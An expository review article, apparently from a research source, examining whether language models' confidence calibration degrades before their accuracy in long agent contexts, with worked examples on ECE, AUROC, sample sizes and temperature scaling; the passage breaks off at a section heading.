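# Whether language models' confidence calibration degrades before their accuracy in long contexts

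## The question and the terms it uses

Accuracy is the share of a language model's answers that are right, and calibration is how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches that share. Both can get worse as the text the model works from grows longer, and which gets worse first matters to anyone who leaves a model to work alone.

Suppose a company is using an agent, a language model that can use tools such as a command line, to move its billing records into a new database. The agent has been running for four hours, and the text it works from at each step now exceeds 100,000 tokens, or word pieces. Early in the run, it opened a file with a note that customer numbers beginning with 7 belong to closed accounts and must not be moved. The operator cannot check each of several hundred commands, but the agent reports its confidence at every step, and for the past hour that confidence has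 been about 92%.

In the first hour, steps the agent reported at 92% confidence were right about 92% of the time, and doubtful steps got lower figures. The hypothesis is that this match stops holding at some context length, before the agent starts making more mistakes.

An operator would like that to be true because it would leave time to pause the run, start again with less text, or call in a colleague. Each further step of a run that will fail uses more computing and tool calls, which is why Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, want to predict failure early. Some losses are harder to recover, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point to agents that make expensive bookings, change databases or issue commands that nobody can undo. The operator could instead approve every action by hand, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy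 in practice* (2026) notes that this becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

However, an operator cannot judge calibration from confidence figures alone, because measuring it requires knowing which answers were right, and an operator who knew that would not need the figures. To detect a failure, the operator would need either a visible change in the figures, such as a flattening or a jump, or test questions with known answers mixed in with the real ones. Without either, if calibration fails before accuracy, the operator will keep trusting the confidence figures after they have stopped being reliable.

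### What makes a context long

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces another. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) uses "context" for the input sequence and "context window" for the hard limit on its size. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* also counts the model's response toward the window. Context length is the number of tokens in the context when the model answers, including its own earlier output. Anthropic's current models have windows of a million tokens, so the billing agent is far below that limit.

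In an agent run the context fills up with instructions, descriptions of the available tools, user messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, and whatever the tools return. Tool output takes the largest share, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* when they examined trajectories from real use. (A trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task.)

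Contexts over 100,000 tokens are ordinary. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers using the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. At the median step, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214. Four unbroken hours of work are much rarer. The average request took 4.3 minutes, but a session keeps its context from one request to the next, so the context can grow long without any long stretch of work. In January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of working stretches in Claude Code was about 45 minutes, according to Anthropic, though systems of several agents already ran for hours. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users in May 2026 delegated a task that would take a person over an hour, but an agent may finish the same task in minutes.

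Developers call the general decline in accuracy and recall as token counts grow "context rot", and it often sets in well before the hard limit on context length. In a long context, a line about customer numbers beginning with 7, for example, competes with everything else the agent has read, much of it stale or repeated. Such details also have to be preserved exactly. One study found that changing a single character in a path or an identifier can invalidate a later action.

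A long agent context also contains the agent's own earlier decisions. If the agent chose the wrong table in the first hour, that choice becomes part of the evidence it uses for later decisions. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes how one early, low-confidence decision can "poison" later steps and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result.

In agent runs, hours are an imprecise guide to the number of tokens in the context, because the software may replace older text with a summary when the context nears its limit. Zhu and colleagues saw this step, called compaction, at least once in 9.7% of sessions. Tokens also accumulate along with steps, so either could cause a decline late in a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) separated the two experimentally and found that the odds of success fell by about a third with each doubling of the number of steps. The odds fell at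 much the same rate when the context contained extra padding, and by half per doubling when the experimenters kept the context short. These figures don't measure confidence, but they do mean that a decline in the fourth hour need not be caused by context length.

### Signals of confidence

A confidence signal is any number or behaviour that an observer treats as the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Researchers use three kinds of numerical signal.

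Verbalized confidence is the simplest kind. The prompt asks for a percentage and the model writes one. Li and colleagues had their agents give a score from 0 to 100 at every step. This adds almost no overhead and works with any model, but Oh and colleagues point out that it lacks theoretical grounding. A written "92%" may have little to do with the computation that produced the command beside it.

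Token probabilities come directly from that computation. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and these can be combined across an answer into one number. Perplexity, for instance, is the exponential of the average negative log probability, so it is low when the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in its answer. These figures take no extra work to obtain where the developer exposes them, but many developers do not. They also measure how likely the wording is, not whether the answer is true. "Account 70413 is closed" and "70413 is a closed account" are the same answer, but its probability is split between them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that training on human feedback often skews the probabilities further.

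Agreement among samples can be measured without access to the model's internals. A researcher asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the generation, and counts how often the answers agree. This takes ten times the computing. The method also needs finished answers, so Li and colleagues judged it unsuitable for predicting failure partway through a run. It is also a poor fit for an agent that changes a live database, because the agent would make its changes ten times.

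These signals measure slightly different things. Hu and colleagues use "confidence" only for the estimated probability that one specific answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for the spread of the model's belief over all possible answers. The billing agent could be uncertain in this sense, with its samples divided among five tables, and still give a high percentage for the one it picks.

A model can also express low confidence by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) treats abstention as a spectrum that includes partial forms, such as refusing and then guessing anyway. To connect abstention to the numerical signals, a system usually abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. Over-abstention is the fault of abstaining when the answer is available, as when the agent reports that it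 cannot tell which accounts are closed although the note is in its context.

Abstention is an imperfect sign of uncertainty, because models also decline for safety reasons or because a request is ambiguous. But operators can observe it without asking the model for anything extra. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company read this as a hint of some calibration, but warned that the questions may not come at the right moments.

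### Calibration and discrimination

Hu and colleagues write perfect calibration as a condition on every confidence level *t* between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr(C = 1 \mid S = t) = t$$

Here *S* is the confidence score and *C* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Of all answers given with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. Real models miss this by varying amounts, and the usual summary of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts *n* answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy within each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

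$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_g - \mathrm{conf}_g\bigr|$$

ECE uses the absolute differences between confidence and accuracy, so it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all answers, is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

Discrimination is a separate property that depends only on the order of the confidence scores. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

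Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets five right. Its confidence is 99, 97, 95, 93 and 91% in the right answers, and 89, 87, 85, 83 and 81% in the wrong ones.

| Confidence group | Answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 5 | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 5 | 85% | 0% | 85 points |

The right answer has the higher score in all 25 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so AUROC is 1.0. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45, which is very poor. An operator who halts the agent whenever confidence drops below 90% would catch every mistake and interrupt nothing else, but one who expects 85% of the answers given at 85% confidence to be right would find that none are.

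A model can also be perfectly calibrated even though its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. If it attaches 50% confidence to all ten answers and five are correct, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.5.

ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten of the first model's answers are placed in a single group from 80 to 100%, its ECE is 0.40 instead of 0.45. With only a few answers per group, ECE can vary a lot by chance, so a reliable measurement needs hundreds of answers at each context length.

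The first pattern is close to what agents produce in practice. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), predicted confidence consistently exceeded the observed success rate for all three methods tested, but the scores were still useful for ranking. The standard remedy is recalibration, which uses past cases to learn, for example, that this model's "85%" corresponds to a much lower success rate. The correction becomes less reliable as the present case differs more from the past ones, so a correction fitted on short contexts may not hold at 140,000 tokens.

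### Misjudging one's own competence

Hu and colleagues define metacognitive miscalibration, a broader failure than miscalibrated confidence in a claim: "The model's self-assessment of competence is misaligned with its actual capability." In their scheme, ordinary confidence should track whether a claim is correct, while a metacognitive estimate of the model's competence, or of the value of an action it might take, should track realized success or utility. The definition therefore covers decisions about whether to answer, think further, use a tool, or hand over to a person.

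A model can be well calibrated and still act poorly on its confidence. Suppose the billing agent reports 60% confidence that customer 70413's account is open, and that 60% of all its 60% judgements are right. Its percentages are perfectly calibrated, but it makes a poor decision if it then copies the record across without reopening the file, which would have quickly settled the question. Hu and colleagues describe a medical version, in which a model expresses low confidence in a diagnosis but gives it anyway because its policy favours responding. A model can also be too cautious, as when it spends nearly a thousand tokens on 2 + 3.

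The wider notion of calibration matches what an operator cares about, but it is harder to measure. Judging a model's decision to stop and ask requires assigning a value to the interruption and to the mistake it prevented. No single formula measures the quality of these decisions the way expected calibration error (ECE) measures the calibration of percentages.

The same paper contains one of the most direct statements of the idea behind the hypothesis. Hu and colleagues write that metacognitive calibration erodes over long interactions because the model's effective access to the conversation degrades while its expressed confidence stays high. Oh and colleagues similarly hold that an agent's expanding context inflates its verbalized confidence. Neither group measured whether calibration or accuracy degraded first. To support the claim of erosion, Hu and colleagues cite a single study of multi-turn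 conversation, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, along with work on how models lose track of material in the middle of a context. The mechanism they describe does not obviously imply that calibration degrades first. If the model loses access to the history and its confidence stays the same, accuracy drops, and that drop worsens calibration at the same moment.

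### Kinds of evidence

Developers publish little that would answer this question. Hu and colleagues reviewed the reports that accompanied major model releases after GPT-4, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.6, and found no calibration metrics. The evidence comes mostly from academic studies, few of which set out to compare when calibration and accuracy decline.

Theory about inputs unlike a model's training data can give reasons to expect either calibration or accuracy to degrade first, but it cannot predict the context length at which this happens. Controlled experiments on input length come closest to a direct test. Researchers keep the question fixed, add surrounding text, and can plot both confidence and accuracy against the number of tokens. In a related design, they remove the answer from the text, so the model should decline to answer. If, at some length, a model still answers the answerable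 questions well but has begun inventing answers to the others, its abstention has degraded before its accuracy.

Conversation studies measure calibration at each turn. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) introduces a per-turn version of ECE and finds that user feedback such as persuasion can degrade calibration. This design makes it hard to isolate the effect of context length, because the content also changes over several turns. If a model gives in to a stubborn user, the long context is not necessarily the cause.

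Measurements during agent runs are taken under the operator's own conditions, with tools, accumulated output and real consequences for later steps. They can show how early a confidence signal separates the runs that will succeed from those that will fail. They usually lack an evaluation of each step, so a run marked only "failed" does not show when its accuracy fell. Oh and colleagues found that few benchmarks evaluate individual turns.

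Records from deployed systems show what people ask of agents and how long the contexts get, at a scale no experiment matches. They are least informative about whether the agents' steps were correct. Before releasing their logs, Zhu and colleagues removed the text of user messages and tool results to protect their developers' privacy, so nobody else can judge whether the steps were correct.

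## What counts as calibration failing first

If the billing agent keeps reporting 92% confidence while its accuracy falls, calibration and accuracy fail together. The conditions for calibration to fail first are easier to see if we write the overconfidence gap as a function of context length.

Let *a*(*L*) be accuracy at context length *L*, and *c*(*L*) the mean confidence at that length. The overconfidence gap is

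$$g(L) = c(L) - a(L)$$

Psychologists score people's overconfidence with the same subtraction, as in *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy*. Now compare a long context with a short one of length *L*₀:

$$g(L) - g(L_0) = \bigl[c(L) - c(L_0)\bigr] + \bigl[a(L_0) - a(L)\bigr]$$

The change in the gap between confidence and accuracy is the rise in confidence plus the fall in accuracy. If confidence stays constant, the gap grows by exactly as much as accuracy falls, and at the same context length. Hu and colleagues describe this case.

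If confidence falls along with accuracy, but by less, the gap between them grows more slowly than accuracy falls. For example, if accuracy drops 10 points and confidence drops 6, the gap grows by only 4 points. An observer who waits for a 5-point change in each measure will conclude that accuracy failed while calibration held. If confidence falls as fast as accuracy, the gap doesn't change.

### Onset and lead

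To compare the timing of two changes, one has to decide how large a change counts. The onset of the fall in accuracy is the shortest length at which accuracy is at least some amount δ below its short-context value. The onset for a confidence signal *s* is the shortest length at which the signal has moved by its own stated amount:

$$L_a = \min\{L : a(L_0) - a(L) \ge \delta_a\}, \qquad L_s = \min\{L : |s(L) - s(L_0)| \ge \delta_s\}$$

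The lead is the distance *L*ₐ − *L*ₛ, in tokens or steps, and is positive when the signal changed first. If confidence is constant and both measures use the same δ, the lead for the gap is zero.

The choice of threshold δ can make confidence appear to decline before accuracy even when both decline together. Suppose both fall by one point for every 10,000 tokens. A researcher who uses a threshold of 2 points for confidence and 5 points for accuracy will place the onsets at 20,000 and 50,000 tokens and report a lead of 30,000. With equal thresholds, the lead disappears. Equal thresholds don't fully solve the problem, though, because nobody can say what change in AUROC is equivalent to a 5-point fall in accuracy. The safest approach is to try several thresholds and check whether the order of the onsets stays the same.

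### What has to move while accuracy is flat

Calibration can fail before accuracy only if something else changes while accuracy is still flat. The simplest candidate is confidence. If it rises, the model becomes overconfident before it makes more mistakes. If it falls, the model becomes underconfident, which is also a calibration failure but a much more convenient one for the operator, who sees confidence drop while the work is still good.

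Discrimination can also fall with both averages unchanged. Take a model that gives half its answers 95% confidence and the other half 75%:

| Context | Accuracy at 95% confidence | Accuracy at 75% confidence | Overall accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 75% | 85% | 85% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Long | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

In the long context, the model still gives the same mix of 95s and 75s, but they are no longer related to which answers are right. The overconfidence gap is zero in both rows, so a study that reported only the gap would miss that calibration failed before accuracy. An operator watching the confidence figures would miss it too.

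The remaining candidate is abstention. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 answerable questions correctly at both 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, but the share of unanswerable questions it declines drops from 90% to 60%. The model is fabricating answers more often, even though its accuracy on answerable questions has not yet fallen.

Here the result can depend on how the researcher counts abstentions. A model might answer all of 100 questions in a short context and get 90 right, then decline 10 in a longer context and get 81 of the other 90 right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered is 90% both times, so abstention seems to have changed before accuracy. Measured over all 100 questions, accuracy fell from 90% to 81% at the same context length where abstention rose.

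Measurements can appear to show calibration failing before accuracy even when it did not. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B on 300 questions, with at most six steps for each. At every step, the agent estimated the probability that its final answer would be right. The average estimate rose from 49% at the first step to 63% at the second and 84% at the third, while the success rate stayed between 66% and 68%. The agent had thus gone from underconfident to overconfident before the success rate dropped to 35% at the fourth step.

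However, "success" here means the outcome of the whole run, so every step of a run carries the same label. Because 299 of the 300 runs reached the second step, the success rate could hardly have changed between the first step and the second. The later collapse also reflects which runs continued. Two thirds of the runs ended after exactly three steps, and 77% of those succeeded. The 55 runs that reached a fourth step were mostly the ones going badly. These figures don't imply that any agent got worse between the third step and the fourth.

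### When calibration improves first

A model that starts out underconfident can become better calibrated as it gets worse at the task. The lengths and figures below are invented.

| Context length | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 0.98 | 0.90 | −0.08 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.88 | +0.13 |

This is the hard-easy effect, which is underconfidence on easy decisions and overconfidence on hard ones. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* also discusses it. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, the model's error rate rises from 2% to 10%, and its average confidence comes to match its accuracy exactly.

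With a threshold of 5 points, the fall in accuracy begins at 32,000 tokens. The signed gap has moved by 8 points at that length, so it has the same onset. The absolute gap shrinks at 32,000 tokens and is not 5 points worse than at the start until 128,000. Mean confidence never moves by more than 2 points, so it has no onset. Depending on the measure, calibration therefore fails either at the same time as accuracy or well after it.

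ECE would be misleading here because it ignores whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The signed gap avoids this problem and, according to Lin and colleagues, needs far fewer cases than ECE.

### Leads that come from sample size

Even when confidence and accuracy begin to change at the same context length, a study may detect the change in confidence at a much shorter length than the change in accuracy. Accuracy is an average of ones and zeros, which are noisy. Confidence scores often vary less, so a small change in their average is easier to detect.

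Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions an evaluation needs. With different questions at the two lengths and one answer to each, it reduces to

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two σ² terms are the variances of the scores at each length. For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference), the *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

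The variance of a right-or-wrong score is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.0475 at 95% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Detecting a fall from one to the other therefore takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.09)}{0.05^2} \approx 430$$

labelled questions at each length. If confidence figures have a standard deviation of 10 points, their variance is 0.01, and detecting a 5-point shift in the mean takes

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.01 + 0.01)}{0.05^2} \approx 63$$

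A study with 100 questions per length has about a 94% chance of detecting the shift in confidence and a 27% chance of detecting the equally large fall in accuracy. It will often find a change in confidence at 32,000 tokens and in accuracy only at 128,000, even if both changed at 32,000.

Researchers can narrow this difference by asking the same questions at both lengths, which removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. In the best case, where 5% of the questions go from right to wrong and none go the other way, the 430 drops to about 150. For confidence, the 63 drops to 32 if the model's confidence on each question at one length has a correlation of 0.5 with its confidence at the other.

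Asking several questions about the same document raises the number of questions needed, because the answers tend to be right or wrong together. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error. Clustering that strong would multiply the required number of questions by about nine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which measures a different kind of change, cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

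The more serious mistake is to treat "no significant fall" as "flat". If a model gets 95% of 100 questions right at each of two lengths, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 6 points either way, so accuracy may well have dropped by 5 points. To show that accuracy is flat, a researcher has to choose in advance the largest change that would not matter, then show that the true change is smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument* uses such equivalence tests, along with a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise. At 95% accuracy, an equivalence test needs about 2,000 questions per length to show that the change is under 2 points with the same 80% power, or about 330 if the margin is 5 points.

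A lead that comes only from sample size can still help an operator, because confidence figures are available at every step without anyone grading the work. Zhu and colleagues' median figures imply roughly 1,100 new tokens per step, so 63 steps cover about 70,000 tokens and 430 steps about 470,000. Both figures would be higher in practice because neighbouring steps are not independent. But an operator who watches the average confidence could notice a change hundreds of steps before one who grades every command.

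Monitoring for a shift in confidence only works if confidence falls when accuracy falls, that is, if the model stays reasonably well calibrated. In that case, the operator gets an early warning because the hypothesis that calibration degrades before accuracy is false. If calibration fails in the way Hu and colleagues describe, with confidence stuck at 92%, the operator has no shift to detect, however many steps they collect.

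### What a running agent exposes

While the agent is working, the operator can see its average confidence, how much its confidence varies, and how often it abstains. The operator can't measure accuracy, calibration, or discrimination without the correct answers.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that no method can estimate accuracy from confidence figures in general when the inputs have changed. The same unlabelled inputs and confidence figures are compatible with different right answers, so a method can succeed only by assuming something about how the new inputs relate to the old ones. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) repeats the point for later methods, and its own method uses some labelled examples.

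Garg and colleagues also proposed a method that often works. Suppose the billing agent got 90% of its graded steps right in short contexts, and 90% of all graded steps had confidence above 70%. The method then sets a threshold at 70% and estimates accuracy in long contexts as the share of steps above it. On vision and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if the agent's accuracy drops to 75% and its confidence stays the same, the estimate stays at 90%. The method assumes that confidence relates to correctness as it did in short contexts, and the hypothesis is that this relation breaks down in long ones.

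Test questions with known answers avoid the problem, but an operator can ask only a limited number. On 20 questions, an agent with 95% accuracy makes one mistake on average and an agent with 90% accuracy makes two, so 20 questions would reveal a collapse in accuracy but not the start of a decline.

### Rare errors, bins and other traps

Testing whether discrimination falls before accuracy requires measuring AUROC while accuracy is still high, when there are few wrong answers and AUROC is least reliable. At 95% accuracy, 100 questions give about five wrong answers. Each then accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top lowers AUROC by 0.20. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* gives a formula for the variance of AUROC that depends on the numbers of both right and wrong answers.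 With 95 right, 5 wrong and a measured AUROC of 0.80, a common approximation puts the 95% interval at roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

Medical statisticians have the same problem with rare diseases. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend at least 100 events, and ideally 200 or more, to judge a model's discrimination and calibration. If an event is a wrong answer, a model with 95% accuracy needs about 2,000 questions to produce 100 events. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a preference for more than 250 events when the differences of interest are small. Error bars computed by resampling the data are also unreliable in small studies. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), on loan defaults, found that they are too narrow with 20 defaults or fewer.

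Another weakness of ECE is that chance alone makes it positive. It averages absolute differences, so random errors in the groups add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that samples of 200 answers systematically gave a large ECE. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it can make a model look poorly calibrated before any decline begins.

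The size of this error also changes with accuracy. When 200 answers from a perfectly calibrated model are split into ten groups of 20, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.05 if accuracy and confidence are both around 90%, and about 0.08 if both are around 75%. If both fell from 90% to 75% as the context grew, ECE would rise even though the model stayed perfectly calibrated.

Researchers can reduce the effect of grouping, which *V-ECE* (2026) also notes. Roelofs and colleagues find that groups with equal numbers of answers give less biased results than groups of equal width, and they recommend estimators that correct for the bias. More data helps most, and *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* repeats a recommendation from psychology of 200 answers per confidence level, or 2,000 answers at each context length for ten levels. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part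 3)*, calibration curves vary widely between simulated samples of 100, even though the underlying model is well calibrated.

Pooling all lengths into one figure hides when calibration fails. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, the ECE of one small model's token probabilities on trivia questions rose from 6.4% on the first turn to 26.4% on the second, after a user had tried to talk the model out of its answer, but the ECE over all turns was 9.4%. Recalibration on pooled data can have the same problem. Lin and colleagues fitted a single correction to all steps of their agent's runs, which reduced the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but only reduced the agent's overconfidence at the fourth step from 28 points to 26.

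Most experiments test only a few lengths, often doubling each time. Suppose a change in confidence first appears at 32,000 tokens and a fall in accuracy at 64,000. Confidence may have changed anywhere between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and accuracy anywhere between 32,000 and 64,000. The change in confidence could therefore have come anywhere from almost zero to almost 48,000 tokens before the fall in accuracy. At 1,100 tokens a step, 48,000 tokens is more than 40 steps. If both changes first appear at 64,000, either could have come first.

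The questions may also differ between lengths. A question about a novel is often harder than one about a news article, so comparing the two mixes length with difficulty. Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their study of conversations by asking for the same answer at every turn. They also replaced informative hints with a placebo exchange, such as asking whether a hint was valid and replying "Yes", to separate the effect of a longer conversation from that of more information. Padding a fixed question with irrelevant text similarly helps isolate the effect of context length.

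Finally, a signal may predict failure only because it tracks context length. Lin and colleagues compared their agent's stated confidence with a baseline that used only the step number. Confidence distinguished successful runs from failed ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.59 against 0.56, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Since operators can already count tokens, a confidence signal is worth monitoring only if it adds information beyond length.

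### What a study must report

To establish that calibration fails before accuracy, a study should report:

- accuracy, mean confidence and the signed gap at each length, for the same questions, with unrelated text making up the difference in length;
- the change that counts as an onset for each measure, chosen in advance, and whether the ordering holds for other choices;
- the numbers of questions and of wrong answers at each length, with error bars that allow for questions about the same document;
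- evidence that accuracy was flat when the signal changed, in the form of an equivalence test or an interval narrow enough to exclude a fall that matters;
- the grouping behind any ECE, and the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would get from the same number of answers;
- how often the model abstained, and whether abstentions count as errors;
- tested lengths close enough together to separate the two onsets;
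- for a claim about early warning, how much the signal adds to a count of tokens or steps.

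## Calibration when inputs differ from training

An operator uses graded past steps to estimate how often an agent is right when it reports 92% confidence. If those steps came from short contexts, the estimate applies to long ones only if confidence relates to correctness in the same way there. Distribution shift is a difference between a model's current inputs and the inputs used to train or calibrate it. A context of 100,000 tokens may be ordinary for a model trained on long documents but still be unlike anything in the operator's graded sample.

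Research on distribution shift gives good reasons to expect calibration to worsen as contexts grow, but much weaker reasons to expect it to worsen before accuracy does.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a correction with a single adjustable number removes most of the overconfidence in many neural networks. A network gives each possible answer a raw score, or logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number *T*, the temperature, before the conversion:

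$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z*ₖ is the logit of answer *k*. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers confidence in the top answer, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a set of graded questions and record the logits.
2. Find the *T* that minimizes the average negative log probability of the right answers.
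3. Divide the logits by that *T* on all later questions.

Dividing the logits by a positive number doesn't change their order, so the model's answers and accuracy stay the same. On a test of sorting small photographs into 100 categories, the method cut one network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. On newsgroup posts, it cut another network's ECE from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Temperature scaling can be applied without logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling gives the same result, so an operator could apply the method even to a percentage that the agent states in words. The paper also shows that at the best *T*, the average loss implied by the model's own probabilities equals its actual loss on the graded questions. The temperature therefore measures how overconfident the model was, on average, on those questions.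 Guo and colleagues assume that later questions come from the same distribution.

Suppose the billing agent must decide whether accounts are open or closed. In short contexts it gives every answer 95% confidence and is right 85% of the time, so the fitted temperature is about 1.7. The table applies this temperature to two invented long contexts.

| Context | Accuracy | Original confidence | Corrected confidence | Corrected gap |
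|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 85% | 95% | 85% | 0 |
| Long, confidence unchanged | 70% | 95% | 85% | +15 points |
| Long, confidence lower | 80% | 80% | 69% | −11 points |

If the original confidence stays at 95%, the correction still helps, but the gap between corrected confidence and accuracy grows by exactly as much as accuracy falls. If the original confidence drops to 80% and happens to match accuracy, the correction makes it too low. The corrected gap then changes by 11 points while accuracy falls by only 5. Recalibrated confidence can therefore become unreliable before accuracy has fallen much, although the error in this case is underconfidence.

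A temperature also can't repair confidence that no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) gives this as the reason temperature scaling failed on degraded images. Where confidence still distinguishes them, one remedy is to use a second network to set the temperature for each input, as in versions Mattei and Loureiro describe. Context length could be part of that input. Fitting such a version would require graded answers from long contexts, which the operator lacks.

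### Accuracy and calibration as inputs get worse

The best-known test of calibration under shift predates today's language models. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained image classifiers and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the intensity rose, with every method of estimating confidence. With temperature scaling, ECE was low for slight distortions and much higher for severe ones.

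It is harder to tell whether calibration got worse first, because the study's charts show the spread over all 16 distortions at each intensity and its tables pool the intensities. The figures below cover the 80 distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, rises both when a model makes more mistakes and when its calibration gets worse.

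| Method | Brier score: lower quartile, median, upper quartile | ECE: lower quartile, median, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.24, 0.43, 0.75 | 0.06, 0.13, 0.29 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.23, 0.39, 0.67 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.18 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.17, 0.30, 0.57 | 0.03, 0.04, 0.11 |

The ensemble averages the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Its Brier score nearly doubles between the lower quartile and the median, while its ECE hardly changes. This suggests that the ensemble's answers got worse while its calibration stayed about the same, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The uncorrected network's ECE more than doubles over the same range. This evidence is only suggestive, because the quartiles of the two measures may come from different distortions.

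Ovadia and colleagues also tested a model that predicts clicks on advertisements, replacing a growing share of its input features with random values. Most of the rise in its Brier score came from worse calibration, but this doesn't establish that calibration degraded before accuracy. Temperature scaling made calibration worse here, with a median ECE of 0.113 compared with 0.097 for the uncorrected model.

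Their text experiment trained a small network to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, then tested it on posts about ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. It did not include increasing levels of corruption, and none of the new texts had a correct answer among the network's ten topics. The experiment could therefore test whether confidence drops on unfamiliar text, but not whether confidence becomes unreliable before accuracy falls.

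More recent studies find the same limits to recalibration. In *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), temperature scaling improved the calibration of image models under mild corruption, but raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five severity levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar reversal by the fourth level for geospatial models on cloud-covered images. It also finds that on clean images, more accurate models tend to have confidence scores that rank their errors better, with a rank correlation of about 0.73, but that this correlation fell as low as −0.53 under severe corruption. A model chosen for its accuracy and useful confidence on easy inputs may therefore be a poor choice for hard ones.

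*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) almost states the hypothesis when it says that calibration degrades faster than accuracy under distribution shift. It says a model may keep 90% accuracy while its ECE rises from 3% to 15%, but these figures come from a worked example, not from measurements. In the example, the share of positive cases changes and the model becomes underconfident, so an operator who trusted its confidence scores would be too cautious.

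*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B on easy science questions and measured its calibration on three other question sets. This tests whether calibration carries over to new questions, but the question sets don't form a scale from mild to severe shift, so we can't use them to tell whether calibration starts to degrade at a milder shift than accuracy does.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

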